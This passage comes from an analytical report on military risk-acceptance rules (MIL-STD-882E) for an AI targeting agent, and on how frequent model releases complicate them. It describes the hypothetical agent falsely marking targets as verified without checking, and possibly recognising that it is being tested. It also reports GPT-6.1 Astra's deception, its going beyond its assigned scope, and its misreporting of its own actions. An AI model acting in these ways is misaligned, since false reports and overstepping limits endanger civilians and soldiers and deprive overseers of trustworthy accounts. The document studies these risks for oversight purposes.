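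OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of a large improvement. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. A similar improvement in the targeting agent would lower expected mishaps from 0.18 to about 0.09 a year. This would move the hazard from level A to level B, but its risk would still be High. Because the simulation counted flags, it could have missed behavior that the monitoring didn't recognize.

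### Who accepts the risk

MIL-STD-882E defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. It leaves the choice of official to a separate acquisition instruction. Since November 2020, the list of officials has been in the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020).

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the user representative concur? |
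|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who is a military department's senior acquisition official, or the Defense Acquisition Executive | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
| Medium | The program manager | No |
| Low | The program manager | No |

The user representative speaks for the people who will use the system and must be a peer of the official accepting the risk. For a High risk, the representative must rank far above the brigade commander. For a test or exercise before fielding, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. Civilians near a target have no representative, although a false mark could kill them.

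These rules give a program an incentive to argue for a lower probability level. If the targeting agent's code changes from 1C to 1D, the decision to accept the risk moves from the department's senior acquisition official to someone one level below. At 1E, the program manager could accept the risk without the user representative's agreement. A program trying to field a model within 30 days would save time at each step.

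The acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed some of the offices involved, but apparently not the rule. In November 2025, the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* created Portfolio Acquisition Executives, who can direct program outcomes, move money and quickly adjust a system's features. The U.S. Air Force gave its acquisition executives the new title in July 2026. In September, *DoW Issuances*, the department's official list of policies, still showed the 2020 instruction unchanged, although the department had amended its main acquisition instruction in April.

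High risks therefore still go to the component acquisition executive, and Serious risks probably now go to a Portfolio Acquisition Executive. The change to Serious risks could help, because an executive who controls money and features can order a fix instead of accepting the risk. But under the strategy, these executives are also expected to deliver on time and under budget, which gives them a reason to accept the risk.

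The reforms did affect the user representative. For fielding decisions, the standard defines this person as someone designated through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the military's former process for setting requirements. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, another process replaced it on 15 January 2026. Until someone updates the definition, a program should document who its user representative is and who appointed them.

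Local rules can also differ. At Arnold, the complex's commander may accept a High risk without consulting anyone outside, but must notify two higher safety offices within five working days. Arnold's matrix also uses the label "Medium" for what the standard calls Serious. An official who reads only the label could misjudge the risk, so the code should always appear beside it.

### What the signer would read

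Suppose the brigade's program asks to field the targeting agent with the officer as its only safeguard. An invented summary for the component acquisition executive might read:

> The agent sometimes marks a nomination as verified without checking the no-strike list or getting a fresh picture. It did this 60 times in 3,000 simulated nominations, mostly when the drone was far away. If an officer believes a false mark, we may kill civilians or our own soldiers. We expect one such strike every five or six years at each command post, or five or six a year across thirty posts. If officers trust the mark much more than we have assumed, there could be 16 such strikes a year at a single post. We could not analyze the model's internals, and we do not know whether it recognized that it was being tested. The risk assessment code is 1A. This request covers one release of the model with its current tools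 and permissions.

An executive could sign a form that showed only "1A, High" without realizing that the rating meant several wrongful strikes a year across the Army. The summary also doesn't call the agent dishonest, because that might start an argument about the model's intentions without helping anyone decide.

The executive should also see which measures the program rejected and why. If a few weeks of work would let ordinary software set the mark, the executive would have good reason to refuse to sign until the program had made that change. If the High rating came only from the rule on incomplete analysis, the summary should state that testers had seen no false marks, because the executive would then be accepting a gap in the evidence rather than a known failure.

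### What reopens the decision

The program must keep the documents that support a risk acceptance, including a description of the system's configuration, for the life of the system. If it finds a new hazard or a higher risk after fielding, the appropriate official must accept the new or revised risk.

A new tool, a new permission or a model update can reopen the decision, even if the updated model keeps the same product name. The main difficulty is that the safety staff may not hear about the change. The Department of Defense requires procedures to keep them informed and suggests including them in configuration control, the process for approving changes to a system. If the supplier hosts the model, the brigade's contract should also require the supplier to give notice before replacing it.

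A new mission can raise the risk without any change to the agent. Suppose the brigade moves from open country, where 1 in 20 strikes approved on a false mark kills someone it should not, to a city, where 1 in 4 does. The expected number of mishaps rises fivefold, from 0.18 to 0.91 a year.

An incident can also reopen the decision even if nobody gets hurt. Suppose an official accepted the risk on the understanding that the agent makes a false mark on 1 nomination in 1,000, or one or two a month. If the logs show five in a month, the accepted figure is probably too low. Under the standard, experience with similar systems counts too, so an incident at another command post or in the supplier's tests could also reopen the decision if it involved the same model.

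Kapusta and colleagues would make any declaration that an AI system is trustworthy depend on continued work to keep it trustworthy, including checks at regular intervals and after particular events. The Arnold rules require a review of hazards every year for High risks, every two years for Serious risks and every three years for the rest. They also require an official to accept the risk again whenever someone modifies the system.

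### When the supplier changes the model every few weeks

Even a yearly review is slow compared with how often AI companies release models. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. This was nearly two months after the GPT-5.6 models became generally available, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later in September and that OpenAI planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October.

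If a program adopted a new model every two months and 20 of the command post's hazards depended on the model's behavior, it would have to review 20 ratings at each update, or 120 a year. Any hazard rated High would need signatures from the senior acquisition official and a peer-level user representative. With 1,000 copies of the agent running at once, 27,000 simulated nominations would take about half an hour. Getting the signatures, searching for new tendencies and testing how well officers catch errors would take much longer.

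The program could keep the same release for a year, if the supplier allows it. The hazard record would be more stable, but the brigade would miss improvements. For example, a program that stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept the model that drew about twice as many flags.

Alternatively, the official could accept the risk in advance for any release that makes no more than a stated number of false marks on the brigade's private test and has the same tools and permissions. Only a release that did not meet both conditions would go back for a decision. This seems compatible with the standard, which requires a new acceptance when the risk changes or a new hazard appears, but it would conflict with a rule like Arnold's. A release could also pass the test and have a new dangerous habit that the test doesn't cover, so testers would still need time to look for unfamiliar behavior.

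Pentagon policy may be moving toward this kind of continuous evidence. The Department of War's instruction *DoWI 8430.01*, issued on 8 September 2026, has sections on continuous testing and on evidence for continuous monitoring.

Choosing measures from the top of the order of preference is the most reliable way to reduce the work. If the agent can't edit the no-strike list or set the mark, a new release doesn't change that, and engineers only have to confirm that the settings are still in place. A program that relied on retraining would have to start again with each new release.

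### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. The second result is very close to the targeting agent's problem.

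OpenAI gave up a product that, according to Gangwar, people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. So a developer can treat a disposition as sufficient reason to stop a release, even when the model is more capable than its predecessor.

A military official who accepts a risk considers a particular mishap, its severity and the exposure to it, whereas OpenAI judged the model's behavior for all its customers at once. GPT-6.1 Astra might have been only a Low risk in the invented laundry tool, but OpenAI's decision ruled out that use too. GPT-6 Astra was good enough for OpenAI to release, but it could still be a High risk in a targeting agent. A supplier's approval therefore can't replace the brigade's own rating.

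The military process has some advantages. A named official decides, the users' representative has to agree to Serious and High risks, and the program keeps the supporting documents. OpenAI's public explanation was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A buyer can't tell from this how often the model misreported its actions or what rate would have been acceptable.

OpenAI had a minimum requirement that the model could fail, and MIL-STD-882E has no equivalent. An official with the right authority may accept any risk on the matrix, including 1A. This can be reasonable, since soldiers may also die if they lack a useful system, but it means an official could accept the risk however badly a model behaves. OpenAI says it also introduced an earlier check for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. The closest counterpart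 in MIL-STD-882E is the requirement to accept the risk of a test before exposing anyone to it, but an official could accept that risk as well.

The brigade could compare each release with the one it replaces, as OpenAI does, and refuse any that makes more false marks. It would need a test that ranks the two releases correctly, but it wouldn't need to know the true rate in the field. The comparison would catch a model that had become worse, but it wouldn't make a bad first model acceptable.

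GPT-6.1 Astra is a good argument for such a rule. It would have come out about a month after GPT-6 Astra and had a worse record of reporting its own actions. If OpenAI had released it, a program that installed it within 30 days and kept the old rating would have understated the risk.
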